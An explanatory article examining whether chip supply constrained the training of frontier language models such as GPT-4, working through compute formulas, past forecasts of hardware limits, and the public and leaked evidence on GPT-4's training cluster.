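# Has hardware supply been a real barrier to training frontier language models such as GPT-4?

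## What hardware does training a language model need, and what would count as a barrier?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and they learn to do this from very large collections of writing. This learning, called training, is a long calculation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months when the model is a leading one. Only a few companies can make such chips. Whether a shortage of them has held back models such as GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, depends partly on facts about factories and contracts and partly on how one defines a barrier.

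### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, almost all of which is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Engineers rate accelerators by their peak speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. The Nvidia V100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, peaks at 125 teraFLOP/s, or 125 trillion operations a second.

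An AI chip, or accelerator, is an assembly of several parts. The processor does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, made by three firms, supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The last manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one device, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this work. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity limits the number of finished accelerators, so analysts sometimes estimate output from just one of the three. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity set aside for Amazon's Trainium2 accelerator to predict 1.1 to 1.4 million of them for 2025. The paper's own estimate was closer to two million, which gives some idea of how rough such figures are.

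A single accelerator is far too slow and has far too little memory to train a frontier language model. At the speed OpenAI's V100s reached in practice, one V100 would have needed about 400 years to train GPT-3. The model also would not have fit in a V100's memory, which is at most 32 gigabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers therefore connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster and divide the model and the training text among them.

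A training run, the continuous job that turns data into a finished set of parameters, moves in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and pool their results across the whole cluster before starting the next batch. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With batches of two or three million tokens, GPT-3's run comes to 100,000 steps or more, about one every ten seconds. A chip that finishes early has to wait for the rest, and one slow connection can hold up thousands of machines, so developers usually put all the chips in one building or campus, on a very fast network. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that accelerator chips account on average for 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a leading training run. The rest of the servers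 make up 29% and the network between them 17%.

### Two formulas, worked for GPT-3

How much hardware a model needs follows from two short formulas. The first counts the work:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. A second pass, backwards through the model, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many FLOP as the first pass, adding the other 4. The estimate leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which would add between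 one and two per cent for GPT-3.

Developers still use the rule, but for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, they count only the parameters active on each token. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about 30 times too high.

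The second formula counts what a cluster can deliver:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves.

OpenAI disclosed enough about GPT-3 to work through both formulas. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the first formula yields 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper's own total is 3.14 × 10²³, and the difference is rounding. Microsoft had built OpenAI a cluster of 10,000 V100s. At an assumed 30% of peak, the cluster would perform 10,000 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 3.75 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and finish the run in 840,000 seconds, a little under ten days.

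The real run was slower. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI measured a speed of 24.6 teraFLOP/s per chip, about 20% of peak. At that speed the run takes 14.8 days. Dropping from 30% to 20% utilisation slows training as much as losing a third of the chips would, and nobody outside the company can see it.

Analysts compare clusters built from different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia accelerator that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.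 GPT-3's cluster was equivalent to roughly 1,260 H100s when measured by 16-bit rather than 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has put the world's total at around 20 million.

H100-equivalents are calculated from chip specifications, which can mislead. Nvidia's H800 counts as one full H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but its memory and its links to other chips are slower. For this reason, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a lower utilisation for the H800 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

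### What the chips are for

A developer with a million H100-equivalents divides them among final training runs, research experiments and inference, so it does not train one model on all of them. Final training runs produce named models such as GPT-4. Research experiments include small trial runs, tests of new methods, generating artificial training text, and training whole models that the developer never releases. Inference, which means running finished models to answer users, goes on around the clock.

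Final training runs account for a small share of what developers spend on compute. Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu put the final runs of released models at 9.6% of the $5 billion, or roughly 7% of the $7 billion total. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of spending on research and training compute. The final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments waste more chip time through crashes, debugging and gaps between jobs.

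Cottier and colleagues had estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, whereas the OpenAI figure implies about ten times. Both can be right because they cover different things. Cottier and colleagues counted the experiments and failed attempts that led to one particular model, and their evidence came from GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research in a year, much of which had nothing to do with the models it released. Inference has also grown. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI was using about half its compute for inference and half for research of every kind, including final runs.

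A company that runs short of chips can choose to limit its users' access, cut back its experiments or postpone its next model. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports on Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. That team was short of compute, but the article does not show whether any Google model came out later or smaller as a result.

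### Three tests for a barrier

A shortage of hardware therefore counts as a barrier only if it stops a developer from training a model, delays the model, or makes it smaller than the developer would otherwise have trained.

The second formula shows why these are the possibilities. If the number of chips is halved while peak speed and utilisation stay the same, either the training time doubles or the training compute halves. On 5,000 V100s, GPT-3 would have taken 29.6 days to train instead of 14.8, or would have had to train on half the text. A developer would give up the model only if it could accept neither.

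A smaller model is the easiest of the three outcomes to miss. On the trend that Kaplan and colleagues measured, halving the training compute and adjusting the model's size to suit raises the prediction error by about 3.5%. Users might never notice, and the company has no reason to announce it. This may well be the most common effect of scarce hardware. Kaplan and colleagues remarked in passing in 2020 that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient "because of hardware constraints".

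Most of the difficulty in applying these tests is that each one compares a real model with one that nobody built. Hardware supply was a binding constraint if easing it would have produced a model sooner or a larger one. High prices and long queues do not by themselves show this. If a developer's chips arrive in March but its training data are not ready until June, getting the chips in January would not have produced the model any sooner, however scarce chips were that winter.

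### Four limits that look alike

A developer may have to wait for hardware for reasons other than a global shortage of chips. It may lack the money to buy or rent them, the chips may take a long time to be delivered and put into service, or it may have all the chips it needs but be unable to get them to work together.

Imagine a developer that plans to train a model on 10,000 accelerators, at 30% utilisation, for 90 days. The model is finished on day 225 instead. Any of four histories could lie behind the delay:

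| What went wrong | Chips in the run | Utilisation | Start of run | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical shortage: the maker has only 4,000 chips left to sell, at any price | 4,000 | 30% | Day 0 | 225 days |
| Lack of money: chips are on sale, but the developer can afford only 4,000 | 4,000 | 30% | Day 0 | 225 days |
| Long delivery time: all the chips come, but they go into service late | 10,000 | 30% | Day 135 | 90 days |
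| Engineering difficulty: faults and slow connections keep the chips idle | 10,000 | 12% | Day 0 | 225 days |

All the rows look the same to an outsider. The model is late, and an executive tells reporters, truthfully, that the company needs more compute. But producing more chips would have prevented the delay in the first case, might have helped in the second by lowering prices, and would have done little in the fourth.

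Real companies run into all of these. Money is the most visible, since buying hardware costs far more than using it for one run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, but they attribute only $40 million, including energy, to the training run because the chips remain useful afterwards. A developer that can rent hardware faces a cost closer to $40 million. The richest developers no longer seem to lack money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and Mowshowitz expected it to need more compute than it had already contracted for. Epoch AI likewise judged from Anthropic's borrowing arrangements that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

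However, even a company with enough money may have to wait for chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that $417 billion of Anthropic's commitments are for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and another $125 to $150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Chips that have been delivered are also not necessarily running. In January 2026, You et al. thought it very likely that Amazon had obtained a million Trainium2 chips for its campus in Indiana, but they could not confirm that all of them were running. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, by the infrastructure team at the American research institute Ai2, uses how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work as its first measure of a cluster.

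A physical shortage is hard to define because chips can exist in large numbers and still be out of one developer's reach. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and according to Forlini its prospectus warns that they could put their own needs first. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests, based on conversations with brokers, that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use.

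The four limits also overlap. A physical shortage raises prices, which leaves the last buyers short of money, and lengthens the queue, which delays delivery. Supply in the strict sense covers the first row of the table, and the third row only when the wait comes from the chip factories rather than from an unfinished building or a missing power line.

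## Why did people expect hardware to limit progress?

Through most of the 2010s, the training compute of record-setting AI systems grew far faster than chips improved. Developers managed this by using more chips and running them for longer, and many observers concluded that they would soon run out of money or of chips. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute.
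2. The largest training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved.
3. Developers can only make up the difference by buying or renting more chips.
4. Neither budgets nor chip output can grow that fast for long.
5. So the growth of training compute must soon slow, and progress in AI must slow with it.

The conclusion contains two predictions, that growth in training compute would slow and that AI progress would slow as a result. The second follows from the first only if better methods don't make up the difference. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much compute growth would slow. A drop from growing tenfold a year to fourfold is a slowdown, but fourfold is still very fast. Most forecasters correctly predicted the slowdown but underestimated what came after it.

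### Ten times a year

Most people who expected hardware to limit progress took their growth rate from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The company estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet (2012), an image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero (2017), which taught itself the board game Go. Over that period, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. It would have risen sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years.

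OpenAI accepted the first three premises but rejected premise 4, on budgets and chip output, at least for the near future. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware of all kinds. OpenAI thought the trend could well continue for several more years, though cost would eventually limit it.

Carey (2018) was less hopeful in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and assumed that the price of computation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest training run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development, between 2022 and early 2023, and $200 billion, about 1% of American GDP, a year or so later. Even if chips were a thousand times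 cheaper, costs would reach these levels only three or four years later.

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, thought the limit was near. He told a conference that compute would keep growing, but that nobody could keep up with a tenfold increase every year (VentureBeat, 2019). By December, according to Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, he was predicting that the cost of a top experiment, then in seven figures, would never reach nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". OpenAI proved him wrong a little over three years later with GPT-4, which cost "more than" $100 million to train, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Fortune, 2024).

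### How much compute does better performance take?

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examines premise 1, the link between compute and capability, by estimating how much more compute a given improvement requires. In theory, a model's error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. In the kind of network the paper considers, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, which multiplies the compute by four again. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the compute.

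Thompson and colleagues gathered 1,058 research papers and compared each model's performance with the hardware and time used to train it, where the papers reported them. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compute rose with roughly the fourteenth power of performance, much faster than in theory. The best model of the day had an error rate of 11.5%. Cutting that to 5%, a 2.3-fold improvement, would take a little over 100,000 times as much compute (2.3 to the fourteenth power). That meant about 10²⁸ FLOP, at a cost of about $100 billion. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend that much. They expected researchers to find more efficient methods or else see performance stagnate.

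"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" used a reasonable price per FLOP. At that price, GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have cost around $200 million to train, not far from what Altman suggested. But the paper underestimated how much buyers would pay. It called the growth in training compute economically unsustainable when a record image model cost about $1 million to train, and within three years OpenAI had spent a hundred times that on one run.

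The extrapolation also depended heavily on the choice of curve. An exponential curve fitted the past data about as well as the power law did, but it put the compute needed for the same 5% target 100 million times higher. Neither curve is therefore strong evidence of where the limit is.

### A correct forecast of the wrong slowdown

The most detailed version of the argument, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), came out fourteen months before GPT-4. Written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it extended OpenAI's trend line for training compute. On that trend, a training run at the end of 2021 would use about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $450 million at Google's cloud prices. The cost would reach $13 billion by May 2023, matching the search for the Higgs boson, and would exceed the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years,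 which was faster than its recent growth, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027.

In a separate calculation for chips, Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year, and found that by December 2025 a single training run on the trend line would occupy all of them for three years. The 35 million was probably much too high, as they acknowledged. Nvidia earned 37% of its revenue from data centres, and they assumed that 37% of its chips went there too, although data-centre chips cost far more than those in gaming computers. The error hardly affects the result, because on a curve this steep, a tenfold error in the number of chips moves the date by about a year.

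They concluded that OpenAI's trend would break within two or three years at most, if it had not already. It had already broken by 2020, when GPT-3 was released using less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. Using a larger set of models, Epoch AI later estimated that the slowdown began around 2018 and that frontier training compute had grown about 4.2 times a year since then. GPT-4 used less than one-eightieth of the compute that OpenAI's trend predicted for its release date, but very close to the amount expected if compute had grown four or five times a year from GPT-3.

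The slowdown came as forecast, but not for the reason given. The largest training run in 2018 had cost perhaps $10 million, large companies could afford more, and chips were plentiful. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that researchers had been catching up with existing hardware, and that runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble. Part of the slowdown is also an effect of measurement, because the original trend line relied on AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of its compute playing games to generate its own training data. When Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and a sister system, the slowdown is milder but still present.

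The slower trend is also much easier to pay for. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and training compute by 4.5, spending rises tenfold in about two years. At OpenAI's original rate, it would have risen tenfold in little more than one year.

Lohn and Musser's further conclusion has held up poorly. They expected that developers would from then on have to rely much more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on larger runs. They named three obstacles to larger runs, which were cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of getting thousands of processors to exchange results without congestion. They thought the last was arguably the worst. OpenAI overcame all three at the scale of GPT-4, which took over 60 times the compute of GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had also estimated that a GPT-4 with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP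 to train, which is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's figure for the actual model. They thought GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned its attention to selling products based on GPT-3, such as the programming tool Codex, and not because of chips.

### Larger models and larger runs

In early 2023 the argument shifted from the cost of training to the size of models. In *The AI Brick Wall*, published in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel (2023) wrote that parameters, training text and complexity had been growing about tenfold every year, and that "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, were close to a practical limit. A dense model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and take three months on 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 accelerators. One with ten trillion would cost $30 billion and take over two years on a million of them.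 The cost rises a hundredfold because a model ten times larger also needs about ten times more text. Patel placed the limit for 2023 hardware between these two sizes.

Patel did not think progress would stop there, because newer chips and more efficient designs were on the way. That made premise 3, that only more chips can fill the gap, the weak point. He was right. Mixture-of-experts models (also called sparse models), such as Trinity Large, avoid the wall because they use only a few of their parameters for each token. Budgets have also grown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The $30 billion training run that Patel treated as impossible would cost less than one company now spends on compute in a year, although that money also has to cover experiments and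 serving users.

In April 2023, Altman said at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, which seemed to confirm the pessimists' view. Meyer (2023) took this to mean that ever-bigger language models were not the future. VentureBeat attributed the change largely to the price of GPUs, but conceded that Altman had not said so. Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival developer Cohere, disagreed and thought developers had noticed they were making models larger than necessary. Altman mentioned physical limits on how many data centres OpenAI could build and how quickly, but he also compared the interest in parameter counts to chipmakers' old race for more gigahertz.

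Altman gave no growth rate or date, so his remark is hard to judge as a forecast. It was also about parameters, but a developer's need for chips depends on parameters multiplied by training tokens, so a company can stop enlarging its models and still need more hardware every year. For example, Trinity Large took about four times as much training compute as GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the active parameters. OpenAI does not publish its parameter counts, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. So even if the company did stop building ever-larger models, its demand for chips did not fall.

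### From money to electricity

By 2024 it was clear that companies would pay for larger training runs, and people began to doubt whether there would be enough electricity. A forecast posted on an online forum that year gave a 33% chance that the number of chips per training run would grow much more slowly right after GPT-5. The forecaster assumed that GPT-4 had needed up to 25 megawatts and that its successor would need ten times as much, about 250 megawatts. The largest data centre the forecaster knew of had 150. Another tenfold increase would take 2.5 gigawatts, more than two nuclear power stations produce. If building such a site took four years, the number of chips could grow by a factor of only 1.8 a year.

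Computing capacity in the largest data centres has grown faster than the forum forecast implied. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, a factor of about 3.3 a year. The forecast implied a factor of about 2.3, including its allowance for better chips. Readers had also pointed out that a training run can be spread across several data centres, as Google had already done with Gemini. The author accepted the point and added a note that the claim was probably wrong.

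### Those who expected the money to find the chips

The optimists mostly disputed premise 4. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, projected that effective compute could reach about a million times what GPT-4 used. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. CNAS projected that private companies could pay for this growth without government help, and that chipmakers would not need a fundamental breakthrough. Time reported that most people working in AI did not expect progress to slow any time soon, and attributed this to steady gains in compute, data and algorithms.

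So far, people who expected chip supply to keep up with demand have been more accurate than those who expected it to limit progress. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, about a twentieth of what it spent in one quarter of 2026. Chipmakers responded to this kind of demand, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips they sell has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The leading developers could also expand their computing power faster than chip production grew, by getting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute.

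None of this refutes premise 4, because a developer's share of the world's chips cannot exceed 100% and budgets are limited. Later versions of the argument mostly change the date when hardware is expected to limit progress. *Slowdown After 2028*, for instance, estimates that a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and says that probably no one would pay the second amount unless AI had become far more capable by then.

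### Is compute what limits researchers?

Others questioned premise 1. Lohn (2023) returned to the subject for CSET in *Scaling AI* and argued that extra compute was producing smaller and smaller gains. On a programming test that OpenAI had used, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the success rate from 64% to 74%, and the projected rate for a trillion-dollar model was only 91%. A system built on GPT-4 had already scored 94.4% because its developers had found a cleverer way to use the model. Lohn also noticed that the gaps between OpenAI's models were doubling, from 250 days to 500 to 1,000, and took this as a sign that companies were losing interest in scale. One more doubling would have put GPT-5 in 2028, but Epoch AI was already testing GPT-5.6 by September 2026.

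CSET also surveyed AI researchers for *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), using a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI conferences and journals or worked on AI in industry. In the spring and summer of 2022, it received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry.

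In the survey, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project of the past five years, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never turned down a project for lack of compute. Compute was still their most popular explanation for the previous decade's progress, with 59% strongly agreeing, but only 40% expected the same of the next decade, compared with 53% for better algorithms.

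These answers probably understate how much hardware matters, because people choose projects that suit the machines they have. One respondent admitted to picking topics that a lack of compute would not limit. Three quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Those who used more compute also worried more about future access, and CSET noted in its summary that the heaviest users more often made extra compute their top budget priority.

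The larger problem with using the survey to answer a question about GPT-4 is that it polled AI researchers, very few of whom train frontier models. Gelles and colleagues wrote that compute was the constraint on large general-purpose models at the time. Musser (2023), who led CSET's first report on the survey, used the results to argue that governments should design policy for the AI field as a whole instead of for "a few important but anomalous language models".

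## What is publicly known about the hardware behind GPT-4?

OpenAI has never published how many chips it used to train GPT-4, how long they ran or how much compute the training took. Nearly every exact figure comes from one leak, which SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023. According to the leak, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 accelerators for a little over three months. These figures are probably close to the truth, because they fit what Microsoft has said and what comparable models needed. But some of the estimates that seem to confirm them are probably based on the same leak.

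### What OpenAI and Microsoft have said

Unlike the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 leaves out the model's size, hardware and training compute. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Some charts in the report use training compute to show that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but they set GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can't get a number of FLOP from them. The most useful fact in the report is that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

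OpenAI also said in its GPT-4 launch announcement that it had designed a supercomputer with Microsoft and had trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as a "test run" of the system. So evidence about where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 is most likely also evidence about where it trained GPT-4.

Microsoft has disclosed a little more. The day before GPT-4 came out, a Bloomberg article carried by TechCentral reported that Microsoft had connected tens of thousands of A100s to train OpenAI's models. The A100 succeeded the V100 and has a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, two and a half times the V100's. Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, would not give the cost of the project but said it was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. Microsoft had hundreds of thousands more chips for inference, spread over more than 60 regions.

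The article mentions ChatGPT but not GPT-4, which only Microsoft, OpenAI and their partners had seen at the time. Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said that the model "wowing the world right now" was built on a supercomputer the company had started building a couple of years earlier, and that a much bigger one was on the way.

Six months later, Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* placed the machine in West Des Moines and called it one of the most powerful in the world. It said that Microsoft's supercomputing systems, in the plural, had been "instrumental in developing" GPT-4, which could mean that OpenAI did the final training run in Iowa or only some of the experiments. That month the Associated Press reported a more definite claim from a Microsoft executive's speech, that GPT-4 was made next to cornfields west of Des Moines. Neither account gives the number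 of chips.

The clearest statement came from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, in a keynote at Build, the company's conference for software developers, in May 2024. He referred to "the system that we delivered in 2022 that trains GPT-4" and compared its size to an orca's. He compared GPT-3's supercomputer to a shark and the one Microsoft had just deployed to a whale. Glenn Lockwood, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the company's largest AI supercomputers, quotes the speech and keeps a list of what Microsoft has disclosed about these machines.

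The animal comparison is not much use for estimating the size of the cluster. An adult orca weighs several times as much as a great white shark. A cluster of 25,000 A100s would have had 2.5 times as many chips as GPT-3's cluster and about six times its peak speed. That roughly fits the comparison, but 15,000 or 40,000 A100s would fit too.

The companies' own statements are therefore consistent with a wide range of training compute. If Microsoft delivered the system in 2022 and OpenAI finished training that August, the run lasted at most eight months, unless OpenAI started before the whole machine was ready. Forty thousand A100s at 40% utilisation could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in eight months, while 20,000 at 30% for two months would have done a tenth of that. Both scenarios fit "tens of thousands" of chips and a 2022 delivery, so any more exact figure has to come from the leak.

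### The leak of July 2023

In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) published information they said they had gathered "from many sources", but the free part of the article names none of them. That part describes GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters, which OpenAI was running for its users on A100s. The hardware figures were in the part for paying subscribers, but they became public almost at once because Yam Peleg, a machine-learning engineer, summarised the article in a Twitter thread. Many people who quote the leak are quoting his summary.

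| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 25,000 A100s |
| Length of the training run | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilisation | 32 to 36% |
| Training compute | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Parameters | About 1.8 trillion, with about 280 billion active on each token |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion |
| Cost | About $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour |

One can check these numbers against each other with the two formulas used earlier for GPT-3. Taking the middle of each range, the cluster would have delivered

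25,000 chips × 312 teraFLOP/s × 34% × 95 days ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The model's size and its training text give nearly the same answer:

6 × 280 billion active parameters × 13 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This agreement is mildly reassuring, because someone who had made up the figures might not have bothered to make them fit. But an analyst who knew some of the real numbers and worked out the rest would also have produced a consistent set, so the match doesn't show that every figure came from inside OpenAI. The cost, for instance, looks more like a calculation than a fact about OpenAI's bills, and it doesn't quite match the other figures. It implies 63 million chip-hours, but running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million.

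According to the summary, utilisation was low partly because of a very large number of failures, after which OpenAI had to restart from a saved copy of the model. But OpenAI's launch announcement described the GPT-4 run as "unprecedentedly stable". These accounts may both be true. OpenAI added "for us at least", and it may have meant that the model's error fell smoothly, as predicted, not that the machines never broke down. If the run went better than the leak suggests, utilisation and training compute could both have been higher. Google reported 46% utilisation for PaLM, a large language model it trained at around the same time on its own chips. At 46%, the cluster described in the leak would have delivered 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days.

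The leaked total is 68 times GPT-3's. According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI had wanted a hundredfold increase. The cluster was equivalent to about 7,900 H100s, less than 0.5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### How wrong could the leak be?

The leaked figures may be only roughly right. The number of chips has the best outside support, since Microsoft referred to "tens of thousands", but the 25,000 chips in the cluster may not all have worked on the training run from start to finish. Developers keep some machines as spares and use others for experiments. If only 15,000 chips took part, the estimated training compute falls from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

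Utilisation and training time affect the estimate about as much as the number of chips does. With the other leaked figures unchanged, the estimate is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.2 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Changing only the length of the run gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ for 60 days and 2.8 × 10²⁵ for 120 days. Varying all three together gives a range from 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (15,000 chips, 30%, 60 days) to 4 × 10²⁵ (25,000 chips, 50%, 120 days).

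The highest estimate is about six times the lowest, but both extremes are unlikely because all three errors would have to point the same way. The range is narrow enough for most purposes. Even the lowest figure is more than 20 times GPT-3's compute, and a university could not have afforded a run anywhere in the range. But the range is too wide to show whether OpenAI had chips to spare. A run that needed 15,000 of a cluster's 25,000 chips for 60 days would suggest that OpenAI had plenty of hardware, while one that used all 25,000 for 120 days might suggest that it had little to spare.

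### Do other estimates confirm it?

Researchers and policy analysts most often cite Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is very close to the leak's figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI had no separate view into OpenAI's data centre. Epoch AI describes its method as a calculation from training hardware and training duration, and grades the estimate as low-precision, which falls between high-precision and speculative. OpenAI has published neither the number of chips nor the number of days, so these inputs must come from leaks, press reports or informed guesses, and the leak is the best-known source for both.

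In his March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example to show how much faster Nvidia's new chips were. He said that training it had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 A100s, and that it would take about 90 days on about 8,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, 8,000 H100s would perform 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which matches the leaked total for GPT-4.

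Nvidia made the chips and worked closely with both companies, so Huang was in a position to know. But the chip and parameter counts had circulated widely online for eight months, and his "apparently" suggests he may have been repeating them rather than drawing on Nvidia's own order records. He also did not name GPT-4. His account differs from the leak only in the length of the run. Five months at the leaked utilisation would total about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still within the range calculated above.

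Better evidence comes from developers who disclosed more about their models. Inflection, an American start-up, announced in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10²⁵ FLOP and that the model was less capable than GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than a year earlier, with older methods. It is unlikely to have built a better model with less compute, so GPT-4 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate doesn't depend on the leak, and it suggests that the bottom of the range above is too low.

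Inflection also said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch doubts this figure because Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on a range of tests, so it presumably took at least as much compute. If Inflection-2.5 took 10²⁵ FLOP and the 40% is right, GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10²⁵. However, Inflection had no special access to OpenAI's records and may well have calculated the 40% from the leaked figure for GPT-4.

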